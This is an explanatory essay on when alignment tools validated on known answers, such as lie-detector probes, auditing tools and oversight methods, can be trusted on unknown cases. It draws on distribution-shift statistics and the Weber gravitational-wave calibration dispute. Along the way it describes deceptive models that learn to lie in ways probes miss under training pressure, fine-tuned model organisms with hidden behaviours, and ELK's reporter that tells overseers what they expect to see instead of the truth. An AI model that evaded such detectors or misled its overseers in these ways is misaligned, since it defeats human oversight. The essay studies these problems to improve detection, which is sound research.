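# Validating alignment tools on known answers and trusting them on unknown ones

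## The argument from known answers to unknown ones

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it goes into tools for checking those systems, including detectors that flag lies, methods that explain what a network has computed, models that grade other models' answers, and procedures that help people supervise work they could not do themselves. Researchers usually test such a tool on known-answer cases, whose correct answers they can get without the tool. They then rely on it for target cases, where nobody has the answer. A good test score is only part of the argument for trusting the tool on target cases.

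### A lie detector and four premises

Take a lie detector for a language model. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, which training has fitted to predict text one piece at a time. Chatbots are language models with some further training. As the model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations. Many lie detectors are probes: small classifiers that read the activations and ignore the text. The simplest kind, which serves as a baseline in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), computes

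P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks w and b so that the result comes out high on lies and low on honest statements.

Validating a lie detector requires statements already known to be lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models, using yes-or-no questions with settled answers, such as whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing. Each model answered once as an ordinary helpful assistant and once under an instruction to play a character, such as a staunch conspiracy theorist. One of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, then judged all the responses, checking that the assistant had the facts right and the character had them wrong, and the first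 author checked the results by hand. The team also sampled the assistant's answer five times and dropped questions it got wrong, to keep only cases where the model demonstrably knew the right answer.

Now suppose a developer takes a probe that did well on statements like these and runs it on a new model whose honesty is in doubt. The model reports that it followed its instructions, and the probe puts the chance of deception at 4 percent. The developer's reason for feeling reassured goes roughly like this:

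1. The answer key, the set of answers that the test treated as correct, really is correct.
2. The tool scored well against the answer key.
3. The target cases resemble the tested cases in whatever makes the tool work.
4. Using the tool does not change the cases.

Therefore the developer can trust the tool on the target cases.

Premises 3 and 4 together make up the transfer assumption, which is that performance on known-answer cases carries over to target cases. Even if all four premises hold, trust is a matter of degree. A probe that missed one lie in ten during the test should still miss about one in ten afterward, and whether that is good enough depends on how the developer wants to use the probe.

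Running the test establishes only premise 2. Premise 1 is doubtful whenever people are unsure what the right label is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, where strategic deception means a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that says something false may be attempting this, but it may also be mistaken or playing a part it thinks the user requested. Von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, including role-play, because the user meets the same falsehood either way. That definition gives a workable answer key for falsehoods the model knows to be false, but many of its labels would be doubtful if it were used for strategic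 deception.

Premise 3 requires resemblance in a particular respect, and the same dataset shows how easy it is to get that respect wrong. In the original version, every false answer came with an instruction to play a character, and every true answer with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction, but it would be useless on a model that lies without one. The team noticed this and built a second version in which the true answers also appear under the character's instruction. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector will generalise only if something consistent happens whenever a model deceives. Interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because liars tend to be stressed. Their limiting case is a model that consists only of an enormous table of stored responses. Some of the responses might be lies, but no pattern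 in the table's internals would set them apart, so training a detector on a thousand of the lies would not help it spot another.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) turns this into a rule for choosing tests. A held-out benchmark should use new scenarios in which the failure has the same mechanism as in the cases the researchers worked on, because a fix for models that lie under pressure may not help with models that lie when instructed to. A distribution shift, which is any difference between the population of test cases and the population in use, does the most damage when it changes something the tool relies on.

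Premise 4 fails when people act on the tool's verdicts in a way that changes the cases it is used on. Suppose the developer uses the probe in reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes a penalty each time the probe fires, the model may learn to be honest or to lie in ways that the probe misses, and it avoids the penalty either way. Selection has a similar effect without any training. A developer who discards every model that fails the check favours honest models, but also dishonest ones that the probe misses. This effect is usually called optimisation pressure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes it in research written by AI agents. When training rewards whatever human judges approve of, the mistakes that survive tend to be those that human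 reviewers are least likely to catch.

### What a detector's score measures

Tests of detectors often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a lie) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (an honest statement). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold the user sets for flagging a lie. If a probe gave every lie a probability of 0.3 and every honest statement 0.1, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but it would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset that flagged none of the 139 lies in it at the benchmark's threshold. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a probe can miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026),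 which tests probes on AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it allowed them on 1 percent.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. It depends on the threshold, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 50 percent on average. The averaging matters because lies are usually rare. If 5 statements in 100 are lies, a detector that always answers "honest" is right 95 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

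Neither score measures the share of alarms that are genuine, which depends on how common lies are where the detector is used. If 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, a detector that catches 57 percent of lies and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of honest statements will flag 57 lies and 198 honest statements. The same detector would have much higher precision on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest statements.

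### Why alignment research depends on the step

Researchers who want a more capable model can check their progress fairly directly. They train the model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that alignment lacks this loop. The relevant test is whether a deployed model takes harmful actions its developers did not intend, but nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious damage to find out. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

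People most need an oversight tool for cases they cannot judge themselves, so in those cases they have no known answers to check it against. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on tasks that require scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose abilities match or exceed those of their supervisors.

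*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes this difficulty in explaining neural networks as a "paradox of explanation evaluation". Assessing an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, and people ask for explanations because they lack that knowledge. Researchers therefore usually test explanations indirectly. A common kind of explanation, feature attribution, scores each part of an input (a patch of an image, say) by how much it contributed to the network's output. To test the scores, researchers delete the highest-scoring parts and see whether the output changes. But an image with parts deleted is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the deleted parts mattered.

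Another response is to evaluate explanations without known answers. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) note that a single prediction can have many explanations that contradict one another, and they propose a way to compare explanations without an ideal one as a reference. Their method rests on three principles about what such an evaluation should do, so anyone who uses it has to trust those principles instead of known answers.

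Philosophers of science call a wider version of this problem the extrapolator's circle. To show that a new population is similar enough to the one in a study, a researcher may need to know so much about the new population that the study becomes unnecessary. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

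Tools validated on known answers may still work on the target cases. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, and note that hoping for this sort of generalisation has worked in many areas of machine learning. But they object that nobody can currently test whether the detectors have generalised. This matters because a developer will want evidence before taking a step as costly as pausing a deployment on the basis of a detector's result, especially if the model's behaviour looks fine.

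### Four ways of having a known answer

One way to know the answer is to build it in. Ott and colleagues paid online workers to write reviews of imagined hotel stays, so they knew which reviews were fake. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) draws on their work. With language models, the usual method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used fine-tuning to produce 56 "model organisms", as researchers call such models by analogy with laboratory animals. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or having a secret geopolitical loyalty. To test an auditing tool, they give it to an AI investigator, which questions a model and submits ten guesses. A classifier then checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour.

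Researchers have unusual control when they build the answer in. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial data because features can be removed from them cleanly, whereas removing a feature from natural data usually means replacing it with an estimate, which can distort the result. However, as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes, a network trained on a dataset with a known correlation between features and labels will not necessarily use those features. Sheshadri and colleagues guard against this problem by checking that each model displays its planted behaviour after training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) raise a further concern in *How to train your model organism*. They write that testing tools on such models "implicitly assumes" that they represent deployed ones well enough, and they warn that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's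 general abilities.

Researchers can also ask experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called sandwiching, adapted from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, in which the model knows more about a task than the people supervising it but less than a group of specialists. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model without consulting doctors or medical literature, and doctors then grade the outcome. The supervisors know less than the model, as everyone may with more capable systems, but experts can still check their results. The eventual aim is to supervise models without experts, in areas where the models outperform them and there is "no grounded feedback" at all, so expert answers can't directly test the method on the cases it is meant for.

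Some unknown answers become known with time. A court that releases a defendant on bail will eventually find out whether the person returns for trial, though *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* notes that such feedback can take a long time to arrive. If the court keeps the defendant in jail, it never finds out whether the person would have returned. Waiting is the most direct way to check a prediction, since it reveals the outcome people wanted to predict. But for the gravest alignment questions, it is also the least usable way. Bowkis and colleagues stress that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

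Finally, a machine can check the answer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a computer can verify every step. If Lean accepts a proof produced by an AI system, the formal statement is proved, whatever the system's record on earlier problems. The system could fail on nine attempts out of ten and still be useful, because Lean checks each attempt separately. Cases like this need no extrapolation from known answers, since anyone can check the new answer once the system produces it.

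Extrapolation can still be needed, however, because Lean verifies a formal statement without checking that it says what the mathematician's paper says. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a system for matching the claims in a paper to their formal versions, and tests it on 98 claims from three mathematical projects. The answer key lists 7 of the claims as formalised, 23 as partly formalised, 50 as missing altogether and the other 18 as in between. The paper treats over-claiming as the harmful kind of error, since a user may then trust a formal statement that is unfaithful to the original. Someone who runs LeanTrail on a fourth project without checking the matches by hand is again trusting a tool because it did well on known answers.

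The seven cases from alignment research test different premises. Interpretability methods and auditing tools mainly test premise 3, resemblance, because their known answers come from networks that researchers built or altered for the purpose. Lie detectors test both resemblance and premise 1, the correctness of the answer key. Reward models, which score answers to steer training, are the main test of premise 4. Debate and assisted judging, and training on weak or easy labels, also test resemblance, in these cases between today's supervisors and tasks and those that researchers expect later. Using tested AI systems to judge their successors tests premises 3 and 4 together, since each generation differs from the one before, whose judgements help to shape it.

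## What statistics says about accuracy on cases without answers

A good test score supports a conclusion about unchecked cases if the checked and unchecked cases come from the same population. Suppose a developer picks 300 statements at random from everything a chatbot said last month, experts settle which are lies, and a lie detector gets all 300 right. If the detector failed on 1 percent of statements, independently each time, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting all 300 right, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At higher failure rates the chance is smaller. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures.

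We can apply the rule without a theory of how the detector works. Random sampling takes the place of premise 3, since any unchecked statement from that month could just as easily have been among the 300. But showing that a detector fails less than once in a million statements takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A bigger problem for alignment is that a developer can sample this way only if experts can settle every statement that comes up. This excludes the target cases, which may be hard for the tool for the same reasons they are hard for experts.

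### Correcting for a different mix of cases

Statisticians have a remedy for one kind of distribution shift. In covariate shift, some kinds of input become more common and others less common, but the probability of each answer, given the input, stays the same. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out a correction that researchers now call importance weighting. Each tested case x receives the weight

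w(x) = p_target(x) / p_test(x)

where p_target(x) is how common such inputs are among the target cases and p_test(x) is how common they are among the tested ones.

Suppose a lie detector is right on 98 percent of short statements and 80 percent of long ones. If 90 percent of the test statements are short, it scores 96.2 percent on the test. If only half the statements in actual use are short, each short test statement gets a weight of about 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5, and the corrected estimate is 89 percent. The corrected estimate is less precise, because in a test of 1,000 statements the 100 long ones now supply half the weight.

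Weighting by length works only if the long statements in the test are like the long statements in use. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies populations that also differ in ways nobody has recorded. It uses language models' results on mathematics problems to estimate how well they will do on altered versions. One altered set changes only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic. A standard correction for the observed differences overestimated accuracy on both sets, with a larger error where the logic had changed. The paper instead assumes a strength for the unobserved differences and calculates the worst case. If the assumed strength is large enough, the worst-case estimate falls to the true accuracy, but the analyst has to choose that strength without seeing the target answers.

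Importance weighting fails when some target cases have no counterpart among the tested ones. For those cases p_test(x) is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and no tested case can be given extra weight to represent them. A developer can then only calculate a range for overall accuracy. Suppose 80 percent of target cases resemble the tested ones, on which the tool is 95 percent accurate, and nothing is known about the other 20 percent. The familiar cases contribute 0.80 × 95, or 76 percentage points, and the unfamiliar ones contribute between 0 and 20, so overall accuracy is between 76 and 96 percent.

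That range is as wide as the share of cases with no counterpart, and testing more familiar cases does not narrow it. A developer who needs 90 percent accuracy overall has to assume that the tool gets at least 70 percent of the unfamiliar cases right. If people use the tool only on cases that experts cannot check, the unfamiliar share may be close to 100 percent. That share can also grow during use, for example when training against a tool's score pushes a model toward unusual outputs.

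### A bound with a term nobody can measure

A developer may still hope to limit the damage by showing that the two populations are close. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for yes-or-no classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it is

target error ≤ test error + ½d + λ

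The test error is the tool's error rate on the tested population. The other two terms concern a family of rules that includes the tool. For a probe, the family might contain a rule for every possible setting of its weights.

The distance d measures how different the two populations are when compared using rules in the family. For any pair of rules, the rate at which they disagree may differ between tested and target cases. The largest such difference, over all pairs, is ½d. Calculating a disagreement rate doesn't require the right answers, so researchers can estimate d from unlabelled cases. In practice they train a classifier to tell tested inputs from target inputs and treat its success as a sign of distance. This gives only a lower limit on d, and the exact value is usually too hard to compute.

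The last term, λ, is the smallest joint error of any rule in the family, where a rule's joint error is its error rate on tested cases plus its error rate on target cases. λ is low if some rule in the family does well on both populations, even if nobody knows which rule that is.

The proof compares the tool with this best single rule:

1. Wherever the tool is wrong on a target case, either the best rule is wrong too or the tool disagrees with it. So the tool's target error is at most the best rule's target error plus their rate of disagreement on target cases.
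2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on target cases is at most their disagreement on tested cases plus ½d.
3. Wherever they disagree on a tested case, one of them is wrong. So their disagreement there is at most the tool's test error plus the best rule's test error.

Adding these together gives the bound, since the best rule's two error rates sum to λ. For a probe with a test error of 5 percent, a ½d of 8 percent and a λ of 4 percent, the target error is at most 17 percent. If λ is 50 percent instead, the limit rises to 63 percent, and the bound no longer guarantees that the probe does better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

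Measuring λ requires knowing the best rule's error on target cases, which requires the target answers. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of those answers would have no need to extrapolate. They treated λ as negligible in their own experiments on Amazon reviews of different kinds of product. Positive words are positive in reviews of both books and deep fryers, so a single good rule probably exists. A developer can't make that argument so easily for lies. They would have to assume that one setting of a probe's weights detects both the lies a model tells when playing a character and the lies it tells for some purpose of its own. Smith and colleagues, who doubt deception detectors, are in effect doubting that λ is small.

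A better proof can't remove λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example, which works with twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. The tested cases are the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always "no", and the target cases are the even-numbered points, where it is always "yes". Each allowed rule has a cut-off and answers "yes" below it and "no" above it. No point appears in both populations, so no point changes its answer and covariate shift holds. Adding more points makes the distance d as small as one likes. Yet any cut-off that gets all the tested cases right gets at least five of the six target cases wrong. The paper proves that, without target answers, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small d, or given only covariate shift and a small λ.

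### The same data with two explanations

Developers often have plenty of target cases but not their answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who knows everything about the tested population and everything about the target population except its answers. It proves that even this developer can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about how the two populations differ narrows the possible target answers to one set of probabilities. In general, finding a classifier's accuracy on the target population is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for it.

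Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of lies and raises a false alarm on 30 percent of honest statements. On a test set that is half lies, it flags 60 percent of statements and has an accuracy of 80 percent. In use, it flags 84 percent of statements. Lies may have become more common while the detector's two rates stayed the same, in which case 90 percent of the statements are lies and accuracy has risen to 88 percent. Or there may have been a covariate shift, in which the sort of statement that triggers the detector has become more common but three in four flagged statements are still lies. Accuracy has then fallen to 77 percent. The developer sees 84 percent of statements flagged in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that a method that gives the right estimate for one kind of shift will be wrong for the other.

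They nonetheless offer a method that often works. Many classifiers attach a level of confidence to each answer. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of tested cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The share of target cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the target cases. Suppose 10 percent of tested answers were wrong and 10 percent had a confidence below 0.7. If 25 percent of target answers fall below 0.7, the estimated target error is 25 percent. Across image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence has the same relation to error in both populations, so it won't detect a classifier that is confidently wrong about new cases.

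### Tools that a test cannot tell apart

A test may fail to identify the right tool even if the data contain nothing misleading. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the training population. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading data, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so using it improved the classifier's test score. In an underspecified problem, a model that has learned the right thing can score only as well as one that hasn't, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

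D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.3 a day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10, so early case counts can't show which pair is right. They show two such fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

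The same thing happens in large neural networks. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects details such as the network's starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones. The team also trained ten models to detect eye disease in diabetic patients, again varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

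Disagreement between the copies can give some warning of errors when the correct answers are unknown. Pairs of the image classifiers disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs, but on 51 percent of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. When two classifiers give different answers, at least one must be wrong, but two that agree may share a mistake.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how a shared mistake of this kind could escape every test that people can write. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system looks for actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take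 it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly, so it should contain the information that something is wrong.

The natural idea is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply training answers only for situations simple enough for them to be sure of what happened. The hope is that a reporter trained on these will also be honest about the complicated ones. The report describes two reporters that this training could produce:

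- A direct translator finds the relevant information in the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. It reports that the diamond has gone.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. It reports that the diamond is safe, since that is how things look on camera.

When people know the answer, what they believe is true, so both reporters give the same answer and get the same score. A larger test set doesn't help, because the reporters agree on every case that people can label correctly. If people mislabel 1 percent of the cases, the human simulator can reproduce the mistakes and score 100 percent while the direct translator scores 99 percent, so selecting the reporter with the higher score would mean selecting the wrong one.

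Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the translator. They find it plausible at first sight that translation is the more natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But their standard is deliberately strict, and they want a training strategy for which nobody can think of a plausible failure. They also simplify by assuming that both the predictor and the person reason with a tidy network of linked probabilities, which real models and people do not. Even with these concessions, their argument implies that a score on known answers gives no reason to favour the translator, so the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a fact about how networks learn. Experiments on transfer from easy questions to hard ones, where the experimenters do have the hard answers, give evidence about which outcome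 is more likely.

Some researchers have tried to add a reason by changing what training rewards. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The idea is that a human simulator's answers should vary too little because it reacts only to what is on camera. But a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to report, from those a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would then vary more without being more truthful.

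### When accuracy follows a line

All these results allow for any possible shift, but many of the shifts researchers have studied are far more orderly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on data from its training population and from a shifted population. Plotted against each other on a suitably stretched scale, the two accuracies often fell almost exactly on a straight line across models. For 1,060 models that sort small photographs into ten classes, a line accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set of photographs. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4 percent. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but the better ones stayed better and the size of the drop was predictable. The pattern held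 for old and new kinds of model and for long and short training.

This pattern is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. A line fitted to models of very different quality can leave differences among equally good models unexplained, and on some shifts those differences are large. Miller and colleagues found such a case in images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95 percent accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on the new one.

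A developer needs target answers to measure directly whether accuracy follows a line and how steep it is. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate this for neural networks without those answers. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no answer key. When accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and position. On the satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. A developer can therefore plot agreement on tested cases against agreement on target cases, check that the points form a tight line, and use that line to convert each network's test accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. On the tissue images, neither accuracy nor agreement formed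 a line, so checking agreement alone would have given a developer warning.

Later work found that both patterns are less general than these first results suggested. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best test score will reject the models that do best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one way this can happen. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels. This may reduce its accuracy only slightly on familiar data but greatly once the irrelevant features change. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*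 (2024) concludes that neither pattern holds for every kind of shift.

Agreement is also less informative when the models are too similar. Developers now often start from one large pretrained model and fine-tune it briefly, which can leave the resulting copies too alike for their agreement to track accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested several ways of making the copies differ, and only starting each copy's final layer from different random values reliably restored the link between agreement and accuracy. Combining models pretrained on different data could also work.

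*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy without answers, found that current methods fail when a misleading feature strongly correlates with the answer in some groups of cases but not in others. The methods did much better on groups without such a feature. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes a wider weakness to existing methods' taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation. If the shift has biased that model's outputs, the evidence is biased too. The paper's remedy is to use a separate model trained on much broader data, which helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

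Researchers could confirm that agreement tracked accuracy on satellite images because they had the answers for those images. In alignment, using agreement to estimate a tool's accuracy on questions that no expert can settle assumes that the pattern continues there. That assumption could fail in the vault example. If a developer trained ten reporters and all ten became human simulators, they would agree about the diamond as closely on the complicated cases as on the simple ones. Their estimated accuracy would be high, even though all ten would be wrong whenever the camera was wrong.

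## How physicists and philosophers have argued over calibrated instruments

Around 1970, physicists had to decide whether to trust a gravitational wave detector without a known gravitational wave to test it on. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space and time that spread out from events such as the collision of two stars. Einstein's theory of general relativity predicts them, but nobody had yet confirmed a detection. The dispute started a long argument among philosophers about whether tests with artificial signals can show that an instrument works on real ones.

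### Weber's detectors and the artificial pulses

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first working gravitational-wave detector, a large aluminium bar that would vibrate very slightly when a wave passed. Heat and stray disturbances also make a bar vibrate, so Weber used two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne, near Chicago, and looked for moments when their signals jumped together. Some jumps coincide by chance. To estimate how many, his group shifted one recording in time relative to the other and counted the coincidences again. If there were more coincidences without the shift than with it, something was probably reaching both bars at once.

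Weber announced an excess of this kind in 1969. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin writes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) that Weber was reporting waves about a thousand times as often as calculations from general relativity implied. Six other experiments found no waves.

A failure to find gravitational waves means little if the detector could not have registered them. Weber's critics therefore calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy into the bars, and they detected the pulses using a linear algorithm, whose output grows in proportion to its input. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm, but neither he nor his critics could detect the calibration pulses with it. The critics also ran Weber's algorithm on their own recordings and still found no sign of waves.

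Weber conceded that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses, which most physicists expected gravitational waves to produce. He concluded that the real pulses must be longer. A strong jolt leaves a bar ringing, so under his algorithm a single event could cross the detection threshold several times and produce several coincidences, where the linear algorithm would produce one. In some stretches of data, his algorithm showed an excess of more than four standard deviations while the linear one showed essentially none. James Levine, one of the critics, pointed out that noise would produce extra coincidences in the same way, so the signal would stand out no better. Ronald Drever had looked for longer pulses and found none.

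Weber suggested in 1970 that a gravitational wave might release energy stored in a bar, which would make the bar more sensitive than the calculations implied. To test this, Drever's group spent two months injecting pulses too weak to detect, to see whether the bar would amplify them, and none became detectable. They also injected trains of five equal pulses. If the first pulse had used up some of the stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but their measured heights did not change significantly. These results are evidence against any amplification that an ordinary push on the bar would trigger. They can't exclude stored energy that only a gravitational wave releases, because the test pulses were not gravitational waves.

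Other evidence against Weber did not depend on the artificial pulses. For example, Richard Garwin of IBM reported that a programming error had produced nearly all the apparent coincidences on one four-day tape. His letter, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, appeared in *Physics Today* in December 1974 with a reply from Weber. It also described a simulation by Levine, who cut two streams of random numbers into 40 segments and, for each segment, chose whichever of nine combinations of thresholds gave the largest excess. This produced a six-standard-deviation "detection" in pure noise.

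Weber had also reported an excess of 2.6 standard deviations between one of his detectors and one at the University of Rochester. It turned out that one recording used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so he had compared data taken four hours apart. He had accidentally tested his method on a case with a known answer, since no gravitational wave takes four hours to get from Maryland to Rochester. An excess that large arises by chance about once in 200 tries, and more often if the analyst tests several thresholds.

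Weber replied that the tape still showed eight events a day after his group corrected the error, and that Garwin's detector was among the least sensitive in operation. He said that the Rochester comparison, which he had not published as a positive result, showed an even larger excess after corrections. In 1976, after most physicists had rejected his claim, he published data in which the excess persisted across a range of thresholds.

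### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, drew a sceptical lesson from this episode in his book *Changing Order* (1985). A good detector gives the right result. But the right result here depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and physicists could find that out only by using a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that no formal criterion could settle whose detector was working, and that physicists ended the dispute through a kind of negotiation, shaped partly by factors such as their careers and plans for future work.

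The regress does not affect every instrument. It arises when the instrument is the only way to check its own results. Collins also studied scientists trying to copy a new type of laser, and Franklin, in *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, quotes his remark that there was "never any doubt about when one was working". Anyone could check the laser's output without relying on another laser.

Franklin (1998) replies in *Experiment in Physics* that physicists can often break the regress with a surrogate signal, a known signal that stands in for the one they want to detect. A physicist with a new spectrometer, which splits light into its component wavelengths, can point it at hydrogen and check whether it shows hydrogen's familiar pattern of lines. If it does, the physicist has more reason to believe what it shows about an unfamiliar substance. Similarly, the injected pulses gave physicists a reason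 to trust the critics' detectors over Weber's.

For the reply to work, Franklin has to assume that a detector able to register the injected pulses would also have registered gravitational waves of the kind Weber claimed. This would be true under two conditions:

- A wave affects the output only by making the bar vibrate, and the rest of the apparatus responds to the size and timing of that vibration, whatever caused it.
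- The injected pulses, together with the separate searches for longer ones, cover the sizes and durations that the real waves would have had.

Both conditions are about bars, electronics and the shape of a pulse. Physicists could gather evidence about these without detecting a wave or assuming anything about how often waves reach the Earth, which was the point in dispute. Franklin's argument is therefore not circular, though it could still be mistaken.

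Collins answers that people can always dispute the resemblance. In a summary of the episode on a Cardiff University page, he writes that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting calibration with electrostatic pulses. Some physicists had calibrated bars with gravity, by moving heavy objects nearby, but Weber could still have objected that the changing pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from a distant source.

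Collins is right that calibration cannot force a determined critic to give in, since any surrogate differs from the target. But a difference matters only if it would change the instrument's response. Weber suggested two such differences, longer pulses and stored energy. Other physicists tested both as far as they could, and the results counted against both. Weber was also in a weaker position than someone whose tool had passed its tests, because his method had failed on the known cases and he needed a reason why it should do better on the unknown ones. Franklin says the physicists weighed all this without a formal rule but still made a reasoned judgment. He also regards the case as unusual, because physicists seldom have much reason to doubt their surrogates.

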